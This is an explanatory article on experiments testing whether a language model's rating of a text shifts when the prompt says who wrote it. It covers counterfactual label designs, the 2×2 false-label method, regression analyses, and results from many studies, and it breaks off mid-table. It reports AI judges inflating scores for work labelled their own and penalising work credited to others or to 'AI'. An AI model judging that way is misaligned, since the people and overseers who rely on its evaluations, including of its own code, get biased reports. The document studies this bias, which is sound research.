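# How stated authorship changes a language model's judgement of a draft

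## The experiment and the question behind it

People often use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to evaluate work as well as produce it. Researchers use them to score answers in benchmarks, software teams use them to review code, and users paste in an essay and ask what is wrong with it. A model used this way is called a judge, and the practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge is often the same model that produced the work. For example, a coding agent may write a change to a program and then rate whether that change is correct.

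A language model judging a draft might go easier on text that it takes to be its own. To test for this, experimenters keep the text fixed, change only the statement about who wrote it, and check whether the judgement changes. Any such statement, true or false, is an authorship label. Judgements often, but not always, change with the label, and it is harder to say why. The model may in some sense treat the text as its own work, or certain words and positions in the prompt may push scores up or down for reasons unrelated to ownership.

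### One text, several labels

The judge receives a text, an instruction to rate it, and a phrase about its author. In a new conversation, with no record of the first, the same judge receives the same text and instruction with a different stated author. Most experiments add a version with no stated author, the blind baseline. Because the text is identical each time, its quality, length and style cannot explain a difference between the ratings. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a counterfactual design.

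Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on a large scale. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, then each rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions. One condition was blind. Four attributed the statement to a human ("a person", or a person from France, China or the United States), one to an unspecified LLM, and four to the participating models by name. This gives 192,000 ratings in total.

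A person can't judge the same text afresh under each label, because they remember having read it before. To compare people with models in *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) therefore had to divide 505 people into five groups, four that each saw a different source label and one that saw no label. The three models in their main comparison could rate the same comments under every condition.

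That study also gives reason not to assume that a label will change a model's judgement. People and models rated how logical comments from news discussions were, and half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. People were more forgiving of a fallacy when the label named a human author. The models' ratings stayed largely stable, with no significant difference between any two labels after correction for the number of comparisons. The direction of any effect is also uncertain. Three of the four models that Germani and Spitale tested agreed less, on average, with statements that the prompt called their own than with the same statements unlabelled.

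### Ways to convey authorship

The simplest kind of label is a phrase that doesn't name a model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) told the judge that an item was either "your own selection" or from "another language model".

Other experimenters do use names. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write 30 short blog posts, then showed every post to all three models with no author, with the true author, or with one of two sets of wrong authors. But if Claude gives a higher score to a post marked "Claude", it may be favouring itself, or models in general may favour the name. Chae and colleagues raise this objection and use anonymous labels for that reason.

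The user can also state who wrote the draft. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked models for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and added a sentence beginning "I wrote the" or "I did not write the" to some of the requests. Neither sentence presents the model as the author, so any change in its feedback cannot be leniency towards its own work.

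Another method leaves authorship unstated. In a chat transcript, the user's turns alternate with the assistant's, which contain the model's earlier output. An experimenter can therefore write a text into an assistant turn (a prefill) and then, as the user, ask the model to rate it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, distinguish this implicit attribution from explicit attribution, where the experimenter states in the prompt who wrote the text.

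Finally, the experimenter can leave the text alone and change the judge's stated identity, and so which name counts as its own. This can be done in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, which often include the model's name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used a single line of the system prompt to tell GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT or, falsely, that it was a rival such as Gemini.

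These methods all keep the text the same, but each changes something besides authorship. When a user claims to have written the draft, the model is also responding to someone who may be hoping for praise. Moving the draft into the assistant's turn also changes its position in the transcript. A result from one method therefore may not hold for another.

### What counts as a response

Most studies have the model give a score. Chae and colleagues used four scales from 1 to 7, and Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings of correctness or of risk on a ten-point scale. A lenient judge gives a higher number on a correctness scale but a lower one on a risk scale.

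The main alternative to scoring is to ask the judge to choose between texts, which can make the same bias look much larger. Saraf and colleagues used both methods and found that labels shifted the share of "best post" votes by up to 50 percentage points but shifted quality ratings by no more than 12. If a judge rates two posts 8.1 and 8.0, for example, a label that adds 0.2 to the weaker one barely moves the ratings but changes the winner every time. A larger effect on one judge's choices than on another judge's scores therefore doesn't show that the first judge is more biased.

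When the response is a paragraph of comments, it has to be converted into a number. Sharma and colleagues first collected feedback on a text without any claim about it, then had GPT-4 judge whether the feedback given after the user's claim was more positive than that baseline. A later section explains how their sycophancy metric is calculated from these comparisons.

Counting errors gives a firmer standard than quality scores do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often a model corrects errors in its own output with how often it corrects errors from an external source. A judge that misses a real error has made a mistake, but it is much less clear that a judge is wrong to give a poem 6.3 instead of 6.0, since nobody knows the poem's correct score.

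### The label effect

Write $s_i(A)$ for the score that a judge gives to text $i$ under label $A$. Over a set of $n$ texts, the label effect of $A$ relative to $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[s_i(A)-s_i(B)\bigr],$$

that is, the mean score under label $A$ minus the mean score under label $B$ for the same texts. Khullar and colleagues analyse the same quantity one item at a time, as the rating under self-attribution minus the baseline rating. Judges do not always return the same score for the same prompt, so one pair of ratings proves little. Both Chae and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues ran every evaluation three times.

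If a label raises the ratings of half the texts by one point and lowers the rest by one point, the average label effect is zero even though every rating has changed. The spread of the individual differences is therefore worth examining as well as their mean.

In an invented example, a judge rates a set of short stories out of ten. The mean score is 6.0 with no label, 6.3 when the prompt says that the judge wrote the stories, and 5.7 when it says that another model wrote them. The label effect of "yours" relative to "another model's" is 6.3 − 5.7 = 0.6. Compared with the blind baseline of 6.0, "yours" raises the mean by 0.3 and "another model's" lowers it by 0.3.

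Without the 6.0 we could not have made that split. The same gap of 0.6 is compatible with very different judges:

- If the blind mean were 5.7, the whole effect would be a bonus for the judge's supposed own work, and the other label would do nothing.
- If the blind mean were 6.3, there would be no bonus at all, only a penalty for work credited to someone else.
- If the blind mean were 6.6, both labels would lower the score, and "another model's" would simply lower it more.

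Saying that the judge goes easy on itself would fully and accurately describe only the first of these alternatives. A study that compares "yours" with "another model's" needs a blind condition to distinguish between them.

The blind baseline is not perfectly neutral. A judge can still pick up on authorship without the label, since some models can tell their own unlabelled text from text by others more often than chance. The wording of the unlabelled request might also matter, but Khullar and colleagues found only minor changes when they varied the phrasing of their baseline prompts.

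### Label effect and self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate text it actually wrote above text of equal quality from others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) stress that "self" is an empirical term, meaning only that the same model wrote and judged the text, and doesn't imply that the model has any notion of itself. Self-preference is measured by comparing ratings of different texts, whereas a label effect is a change in the rating of the same text when its stated author changes.

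A label effect and self-preference can each occur without the other. In the study by Saraf and colleagues, each model picked its own post as the best of three between 45% and 50% of the time, compared with about 33% for a judge with no preference. This cannot be a label effect, because the posts were unlabelled. It might be self-preference, or the posts might have been better by the judge's standards. Lehr and colleagues point out that a model may treat a certain style as good and therefore both write in it and reward it, much as a person might imitate an admired author. Conversely, a judge that adds 0.3 to the score of anything marked "yours" has a label effect, but might not favour its own writing in a blind test.

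Suppose a judge sees correctly labelled stories and gives its own a mean score of 6.3 and another model's a mean of 5.7. With only true labels, the difference could come from the labels or from the stories. To find out which, the experimenter also has to swap the labels, so that the judge sees its own stories marked as the other model's and the other model's stories marked as its own. Crossing the two labels with the two actual sources gives four cells, so this is called a 2×2 design. The table shows three invented judges and assumes that the two sets of stories are equally good.

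| Invented judge | Own story, "yours" | Own story, "another model's" | Other's story, "yours" | Other's story, "another model's" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the label | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Follows the actual source | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Gives a bonus only when both agree | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The outer two columns hold the true labels, and there the three judges are identical. The false labels in the middle separate them.

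Statisticians describe the pattern with three quantities. Chae and colleagues fit a model of the form

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_L\,\text{label}+\beta_A\,\text{actual}+\beta_{LA}(\text{label}\times\text{actual})+\dots$$

where the remaining terms allow for strict and generous judges and for better and worse items. The coefficient $\beta_L$ captures the effect of the displayed label and $\beta_A$ the effect of the actual source. The interaction, $\beta_{LA}$, measures whether the label works differently on the judge's own items than on other people's. For the judge in the first row only the label matters, and for the judge in the second only the source does. In the third row the label is worth 0.6 on the judge's own stories and nothing on anyone else's, so the interaction is large.

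Chae and colleagues chose pairs of items, one from the judge and one from another model, to which the judge had already given nearly equal blind scores. This helps isolate the effect of the label, but it also means that $\beta_A$ should be near zero whether or not the judge has a blind preference for its own items. Self-preference has to be tested on the blind scores before matching, which they did in a separate experiment.

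Panickssery and colleagues ran an early version of the false-label test in which the judge chose between two news summaries instead of giving a score. They measured the judge's average confidence in the summary it had actually written. For GPT-4 on XSUM, a collection of articles with one-sentence summaries, this was 0.71 without labels, 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels. On CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries run to three or four lines, the figures were 0.91, 0.94 and 0.89. When the labels were swapped, GPT-4 mostly followed them on XSUM but still preferred its own summaries on CNN/DailyMail, which suggests that the size of the label effect can depend on the kind of text.

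### Four readings of a label effect

Once a well-designed experiment has found a label effect, there are at least four ways to explain it:

- The author's reputation: the judge scores the text by what it associates with the supposed author, and would do so whether or not that author was itself.
- Accommodation of the person asking: the judge shifts its verdict towards what the user seems to want.
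- A habit tied to conversational role: the judge handles text in the assistant's turn differently from text in the user's turn, whoever wrote it.
- Self-attribution: the judge treats the text as something it produced, in a way that goes beyond repeating or reacting to the label.

More than one of the four readings can be true. A user's "I wrote this" and a draft in the assistant's turn may well affect the model's judgement through different mechanisms. The readings differ mainly in their predictions for cases where the label is false or two cues to authorship conflict.

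## Identical items labelled "your own" or "another language model"

Anonymous labels prevent any particular model's reputation from affecting the result, but a judge may still recognise the style of a text it actually wrote. In August 2026, Chae and colleagues tried to remove this problem too by using items that contain no writing by any of the models. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model produced items and judged all ten models' items.

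### Story constraints instead of prose

The items are short lists of ingredients for a story. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, built a library of 200 constraints, each a one-sentence description of an event, a character, a setting or a point of style. They asked each model to pick the 20 constraints that it considered most useful for a single story. Every model did this 30 times, which gave 300 sets, and nobody wrote stories from them.

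If the task had used essays, a judge could have scored its own highly because it contained the model's favourite words and sentence shapes, because the model finds its own phrasing more predictable than other people's, or because the essay may have been better than the others. In the constraint task, every sentence comes from the same library, so only the choice of constraints depends on who picked them.

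Comparing "own" and "other" is meaningful only if the models' choices still differ. To check this, Chae and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets by the same model using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of constraints in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Random picking gives an average of 0.054, or about two shared constraints out of 20. All ten models exceeded this. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent at 0.405, or 11 to 12 shared constraints, while Mistral Large 3 reached only 0.072, or fewer than three.

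Chae and colleagues also ran a simple classifier, which takes one set, finds the five most similar sets among the other 299, and guesses the source from those neighbours. It named the right model for 152 of the 300 sets, or 50.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. It identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's sets and all 30 of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only four of Grok 4.3's and three of Mistral's. This result shows that the sets carry a signature, but not that a judge can detect it, because a judge sees only one set while the classifier had 299 others for comparison. They suspect that the signature is too weak for a judge to detect.

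### Blind scores

In the first experiment, every judge rated all 300 sets three times with no authorship label, for a total of 9,000 runs. The judges rated each set from 1 to 7 on four scales. Originality measures whether the combination of constraints breaks with familiar story patterns, and Coherence measures whether the constraints can fit in one story without contradiction. Dimensionality measures whether the constraints depend on each other for their meaning, and Tellability measures whether the resulting story would have a point worth telling.

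Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap in favour of its own sets, at 4.88 against 3.79 (+1.09). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest gap in the other direction, at 3.75 against 4.65 (−0.90). These raw figures are weak evidence of favouritism or modesty, because nearly every judge ranked Kimi's sets among the best.

Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each judge, each source and each item its own adjustment:

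$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_S\,\text{self}+u_{\text{judge}}+u_{\text{selector}}+u_{\text{set}}+\varepsilon$$

The variable "self" is 1 when the judge picked the set and 0 when another model did. The term $u_{\text{judge}}$ accounts for how strict or generous each judge is, $u_{\text{selector}}$ for models that generally pick better or worse sets, and $u_{\text{set}}$ for repeated ratings of the same set. The term $\varepsilon$ is noise. $\beta_S$ is the number of points by which a judge's score for its own set exceeds what its usual strictness and the set's quality would predict.

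With all ten judges, $\beta_S$ was +0.181, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.23. But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 barely distinguished between sets, with at least 81% of their ratings on every scale falling on two adjacent scores. Without those two judges, the coefficient dropped to +0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The only remaining effect was on Originality, where judges marked their own sets down by 0.133.

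These two judges' own raw gaps were only +0.04 and −0.08, and the way the regression works likely explains how they could still produce the effect. If other judges rate Llama's sets poorly, the regression predicts that Llama will too. A judge that gives almost everything the same score will not, and the regression counts the difference as self-preference even though the judge has shown no preference. Chae and colleagues had reason to look for this kind of problem, because they cite *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality.

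Dropping two of the ten judges was a discretionary choice, and a second analysis that keeps them and lets the self effect differ between judges is less conclusive. The average stays at +0.181, but the interval widens to −0.08 to 0.44 because the judges vary so much (a standard deviation of 0.41). That interval is compatible with no average self-preference and also with quite a large one. The claim that blind self-preference disappears fits the eight-judge analysis better than the full sample.

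Other blind tests disagree with each other. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, papers and films. The models preferred machine-written text in general, but their additional preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Those descriptions were ordinary prose, so a judge can lack a blind preference for its own text even when it has a style to recognise.

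### The same set under both labels

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues built 40 pairs for each judge, each with one set the judge had picked and one another model had picked. The judge's own blind averages for the two sets had to be within 0.25 points of each other, and its scores on each scale within one point. The judge then rated the sets one at a time, three times under each of the two labels, for a total of 4,800 runs across ten judges.

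The label stands in the opening sentence of the prompt, which presents the set as "your own selection" or attributes it to "another language model". The average scores were:

| Actual source | Label: "your own" | Label: "another language model" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |

These four averages give the three coefficients introduced earlier, with the bottom row's 4.48 as the baseline. Changing only the label raises that score to 4.91, so the label effect $\beta_L$ is +0.43. Changing only the actual source raises it to 4.50, so $\beta_A$ is +0.02. The interaction $\beta_{LA}$ is the label effect with the source changed minus the label effect with it unchanged, 0.42 − 0.43 = −0.01. The full regression, which also adjusts for judges and individual sets, gives the same three values, and only the label effect is statistically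 significant.

The near-zero interaction means that the "your own" label had about the same effect whether the judge had picked the set or had never seen it. If the judges had recognised their earlier choices, a false label would have conflicted with what they recognised and should have had less effect than a true one. Either they could not recognise their sets, or they did and followed the label anyway. If Chae and colleagues are right that the signature is too faint to notice, the result can't be extended to an essay in a style that the judge knows well. GPT-4 still preferred its own CNN/DailyMail summaries when the labels were swapped, as described above, which is a reason for caution here. The confidence intervals on individual scales are also wide enough to include an interaction of about a tenth of a point.

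The label effect was larger for Dimensionality (+0.57) and Originality (+0.53) than for Tellability (+0.32) and Coherence (+0.29). Coherence is perhaps the least subjective of the four, since it asks about contradictions, so we would expect this ordering if labels have more influence when a judge has less evidence to use. In the blind experiment, Originality had been the only scale on which judges tended to mark their own sets down.

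### Differences between judges

An effect of +0.43 could be a bonus for one label, a penalty for the other, or both. To find out which, Chae and colleagues compared each judge's labelled scores with its scores from the blind experiment. The table shows these deviations alongside the raw blind gap. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns, calculated before rounding.

| Judge | Own minus others', blind | "Your own" relative to blind | "Another language model" relative to blind | Label effect |
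|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
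| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges scored items higher when they were labelled "your own" than when they were labelled "another language model". The first six raised "own" items and lowered "other" items. Chae and colleagues call this pattern symmetric, but the term describes only the directions of the changes. All six lowered "other" items by more than they raised "own" items, and for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the drop was four times as large as the rise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 raised "own" items without reliably changing the others. GPT-5.5 lowered "other" items and left "own" items where they were. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but "other" items more.

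Averaged over the ten judges, the deviations are +0.15 under "your own" and −0.28 under "another language model". About two thirds of the label effect is therefore a penalty on work attributed to another model, and the rest is inflation of scores for work the judges believe to be their own.

A judge's blind gap is also a poor guide to how it will respond to the label. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was harshest on its own sets when it didn't know whose they were, yet it had the largest label effect. GPT-5.5 had the second-largest blind gap in its own favour and gave no bonus for "your own".

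The label effect remains clear when each judge counts as a single observation. The ten values in the last column still average 0.43, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.55. This check is needed because the regression for the labelled experiment does not let the label effect vary between judges, so 4,800 ratings may make the average look more certain than a sample of ten judges justifies. Żatuchin's reanalysis shows how much this can matter. When he treated every choice as separate evidence, the preference for a model's own text was 3.9 standard errors from zero, but his more careful test found nothing significant.

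### Research proposals

Picking story constraints is an unusual task, so Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment on full-length text. The ten models each wrote three research proposals on each of three topics, 90 in all. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. The judges scored them on the 1-to-10 scales of the review form that expert reviewers had used in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Chae and colleagues used the blind scores to form 85 pairs, each with one proposal by the judge and one by another model. The two proposals' Overall scores differed by at most 0.5.

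| Scale | Effect of "own" label relative to "other" | p |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 | < 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | < 0.001 |
| Expected Effectiveness | +0.047 | 0.202 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | 0.016 |

Actual authorship and the interaction again made no significant difference. The label had a smaller effect than in the original study, shifting the Overall score by about 2% of the range (0.196 on a scale from 1 to 10), compared with about 7% (0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7). The replication changed the task, the form and the kind of item at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which change weakened the effect.

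Judges rated the same proposals as more novel and more exciting but less feasible when the proposals were labelled "your own". This looks more like a changed impression of the proposals than general leniency, the simplest explanation of the main result, because a lenient judge should raise every score. Judges may, for instance, associate novelty with difficulty, so a label that makes an idea seem bolder also makes it seem less practical. Chae and colleagues conclude only that the direction of the shift depends on what the scale measures.

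The Feasibility result is also the least secure of the four significant ones. A strict correction for testing five scales would multiply its p-value by five, to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. These estimates compare the two labels with each other, so the gap of 0.116 could come from a lower score for "own" proposals or a higher score for those credited to another model.

### The wording of the labels

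The two labels differ in more than whether the judge is the author, because "another language model" also identifies the author as an AI. Sun and colleagues found that LLM judges trust the same information less when it is labelled as AI-generated rather than human-written. That penalty, which a later section covers, could account for part of the −0.28 here. The judge could infer that its "own" work is also AI-generated, but only the label "another language model" draws attention to AI authorship.

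A dislike of AI-labelled work could explain GPT-5.5's whole label effect, which is a penalty on "another language model", without the model favouring work labelled "your own". That dislike could not explain why Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a bonus to "your own", since neither showed a reliable penalty on "another language model".

Chae and colleagues did not test two labels that would help explain the penalty and the bonus. The first is "a person's selection". If judges scored sets with this label as low as those labelled "another language model's", the penalty would apply to anyone other than the judge. If they kept the blind score or raised it, the AI wording would be the more likely cause. The second label would credit the set to the user, which would test whether the bonus is specific to the judge's own work. A judge that raised the user's scores just as much might only be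 avoiding criticism of a participant in the conversation.

The sample prompts in the appendix differ in another way. The blind prompt describes the set as 20 constraints "chosen from a larger pool". The "your own" prompt adds that the judge picked them earlier as "most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". This tells the judge both who selected the constraints and that the selector considered them the most useful available. The judge could take this as evidence that the constraints probably meet its own standards. It might also avoid a low score because that would contradict its reported choice. Either response would raise the score without any special leniency towards its own work.

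The extra clause also weakens the comparison with the blind scores, because part of each deviation may come from the description of the set rather than the label. If the prompt for "another language model" has the same clause, the difference between the two labels is unaffected. The description might also have lowered Llama 4 Maverick's scores under both labels, although Chae and colleagues connect the lower scores with the model's poor ability to tell sets apart.

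Matching creates a related problem, because Chae and colleagues used the same blind scores both to select the pairs and as the baseline. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and other models' sets 3.79, so pairing sets with nearly equal scores favours Kimi's lower-rated sets and other models' higher-rated ones. Each blind score is an average of only three runs, so some of these scores are low or high partly by chance. When Kimi rates the sets again, regression to the mean should tend to raise the scores of its own sets and lower those of the others, regardless of the labels.

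This problem does not affect the label effect of 0.43, because every set appears under both labels and any drift changes both scores equally. The division into bonus and penalty is less secure, because the upward and downward drifts may not cancel completely for every judge. They should partly cancel, since each label covers equal numbers of own and other sets. A fresh set of unlabelled ratings, using the same opening sentence without naming the author, would have removed both this problem and the one about the extra clause.

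Finally, the experiments can't show whether the labels made the judges less accurate, because story constraints have no correct score and Chae and colleagues did not check their four scales against human ratings. The researchers leave open whether the effect would appear in tasks with verifiable answers.

### The same wording on tasks with right answers

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tried nearly identical wording on such a task in a small pilot. They paired drafts that broke an explicit instruction, such as to write entirely in capitals, with edits that a program had confirmed as valid fixes. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku then accepted or rejected each edit. The prompt described the draft as "a draft you wrote" or "a draft written by another AI model", and nothing else changed.

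The models accepted 44.3% of the valid fixes to drafts labelled "their own" and 43.5% of those to drafts labelled as the other model's, which gives no sign that they protected their own work. The pilot used only 35 fixes across 11 drafts, so the uncertainty is about 9.5 percentage points either way, and a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. About half of the rejections had nothing to do with authorship, because the models saw several near-duplicate fixes and rejected some as redundant. Guey and Bougault regard the pilot as inconclusive. They also object to this kind of label in principle, because the model is told it wrote a draft that it did not write in that conversation. In their later pilots, the model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept each edit in the same conversation where it had written it.

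An earlier experiment on factual questions found a large effect. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice attributed to another LLM, and then gave a final answer. It changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer, compared with 32.5% when the answer was hidden. In a follow-up, the prompt said that the visible answer came from another LLM of similar size. The rates were then 33.2% when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it.

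Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model sticks to an answer only when it is the model's own. But the follow-up prompt also included a warning that the other LLM's accuracy was unknown, which the original prompt did not attach to the model's own answer. Some of the extra switching may come from that warning. The task also differs from a rating experiment, because the model is deciding whether to keep an answer rather than judging how good it is.

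Models do not always favour the contribution labelled as their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied groups of models that exchange answers to a problem before settling on one, with prompts that distinguish a model's own previous answer from its peers'. The models uncritically adopted a peer's answer far more often than they stubbornly kept their own. The results also depend on how the authorship is conveyed. Khullar and colleagues found only a weak effect when they stated authorship in words. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) put model names on documents he had written himself and found no consistent advantage for the judge's own model family.

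## Labels that name a model or say "human" or "AI"

If an author's reputation can explain label effects, a label should change scores even when it doesn't refer to the judge. Reputation could also contribute to the effect of "you wrote this", because the judge learns from that label what kind of author wrote the text.

### Model names

The blog posts in the experiment by Saraf and colleagues covered ten titles. For each title, each judge chose the best of the three models' posts. In the first set of false labels, ChatGPT's posts carried the name Gemini, Gemini's carried the name Claude, and Claude's carried the name ChatGPT. The second set rotated the names the other way. The table shows how often each judge chose the posts it had actually written.

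| Judge | Own posts, no label | Own posts, true name | Own posts, false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 44.66% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.32% | 51.35% as "Claude" |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60% | 54.15% as "ChatGPT", 18.48% as "Gemini" |

Of the three judges, only Claude chose its own posts more often once the true names appeared. If judges generally favoured work labelled as their own, all three should have done so. Gemini almost stopped choosing its own posts when they carried its name, but chose the same posts about half the time when they carried Claude's.

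The other judges reacted to the names in much the same way. With true labels, all three chose Claude's posts most often (54% to 60% of the time), while Gemini's posts got 1.34% of ChatGPT's votes and none of Claude's. The simplest explanation is that the judges, including Gemini, favour texts labelled "Claude" and mark down texts labelled "Gemini" because of the names' reputations. Saraf and colleagues suggest that models pick up such associations in training, but did not test this.

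Claude's rise from 46.7% to 60% looks like favouritism until we compare it with what another judge did. Write $E_j(k)$ for the change in judge $j$'s votes for model $k$'s posts when the true names appear. With $K$ judges, the part of judge $j$'s response to its own name that reputation does not explain is roughly

$$E_j(j)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq j}E_i(j),$$

its own response minus the average response of the other judges. Claude's own response was +13.3 points. ChatGPT, which had not written the posts, moved towards them by 11 points, so a comparison with ChatGPT alone leaves about 2 points for ownership.

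Even those 2 points may come from the voting format, in which a vote taken from one model must go to another. The published percentages imply that, without labels, Claude gave about 12% of its votes to Gemini's posts and 41% to ChatGPT's. With true labels, it gave them 0% and 40%, so nearly all of Claude's gain came from votes it stopped giving to Gemini.

Saraf and colleagues write that, under the first set of false labels, evaluators "consistently favored outputs they believed to be their own". Their figures contradict this for two of the three judges. Gemini gave 51.35% of its votes to posts labelled "Claude", so at most 48.65% went to posts labelled "Gemini". Claude gave 54.15% to posts labelled "ChatGPT", so at most 45.85% went to posts labelled "Claude". Each judge had actually written the posts it favoured most, which were labelled with a rival's name. The two judges may have preferred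 their own writing, but this preference did not hold under every label, since Claude's votes for its own posts fell to 18.48% when they were labelled "Gemini".

Saraf and colleagues used only ten titles. Percentages such as 46.7% cannot come from ten votes, so each judge must have voted several times on the same posts, which adds much less evidence than new posts would. They do not state the number of votes or report significance tests. The 40-point swing in Gemini's votes for its own posts is hard to explain by chance, but ChatGPT's 5-point drop could easily be noise.

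### "Human" and "AI"

With a broader label, the judge learns only whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested such labels with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 retell the incident in the same 30 styles. People and models then chose which version matched the named style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. In a second study, 14 models wrote versions and judged one another's.

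| Judges | AI version chosen, no label | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The models in the first study had no preference between Queneau and GPT-4 without labels, but with labels they mostly chose whichever version the prompt attributed to a human. All 13 models shifted more than people did on average. The last column can't separate a penalty for "AI" from a bonus for "human", because swapping changes both labels at once.

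The original labels also named Queneau and GPT-4, so the judges might have been deferring to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the model experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The shift was about as large each time, so Queneau's fame was evidently not the main cause, and describing the AI as award-winning did little to reduce the shift.

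Sun and colleagues asked for ratings of single texts, which avoids the exaggeration that comes with forced choices. They took 150 health questions with answers written by professionals, had GPT-4o write a second answer to each, and presented answers of both kinds as either human-authored or AI-generated. Forty people read 12 answers each, and no one saw the same answer under both labels. These are their average trust ratings out of 5:

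| Actual source | "Human" label | "AI" label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 | 0.14 |

People trusted answers slightly more under the human label, by 0.13 overall, but the actual source had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o's answers scoring 0.23 higher than the professionals'. (The article's text describes the source effect as the smaller of the two, which does not fit these averages.) Eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also all scored GPT-4o's answers above the professionals' and gave higher trust scores under the human label, though not every label difference was significant.

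Sun and colleagues also replaced the label with a meaningless tag in the same position. The models' trust scores were then closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label, which suggests that most of the gap is a penalty for "AI" rather than a bonus for "human".

The Italian study Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, adds a third label, for a human working with an AI. ChatGPT wrote three children's stories in the manner of Roald Dahl. Four models, among them GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, filled in a questionnaire about each story 100 times under each label, 3,600 questionnaires in all. These are some of the averages:

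| Item | Human | Human and AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1 to 7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could win a literary prize (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

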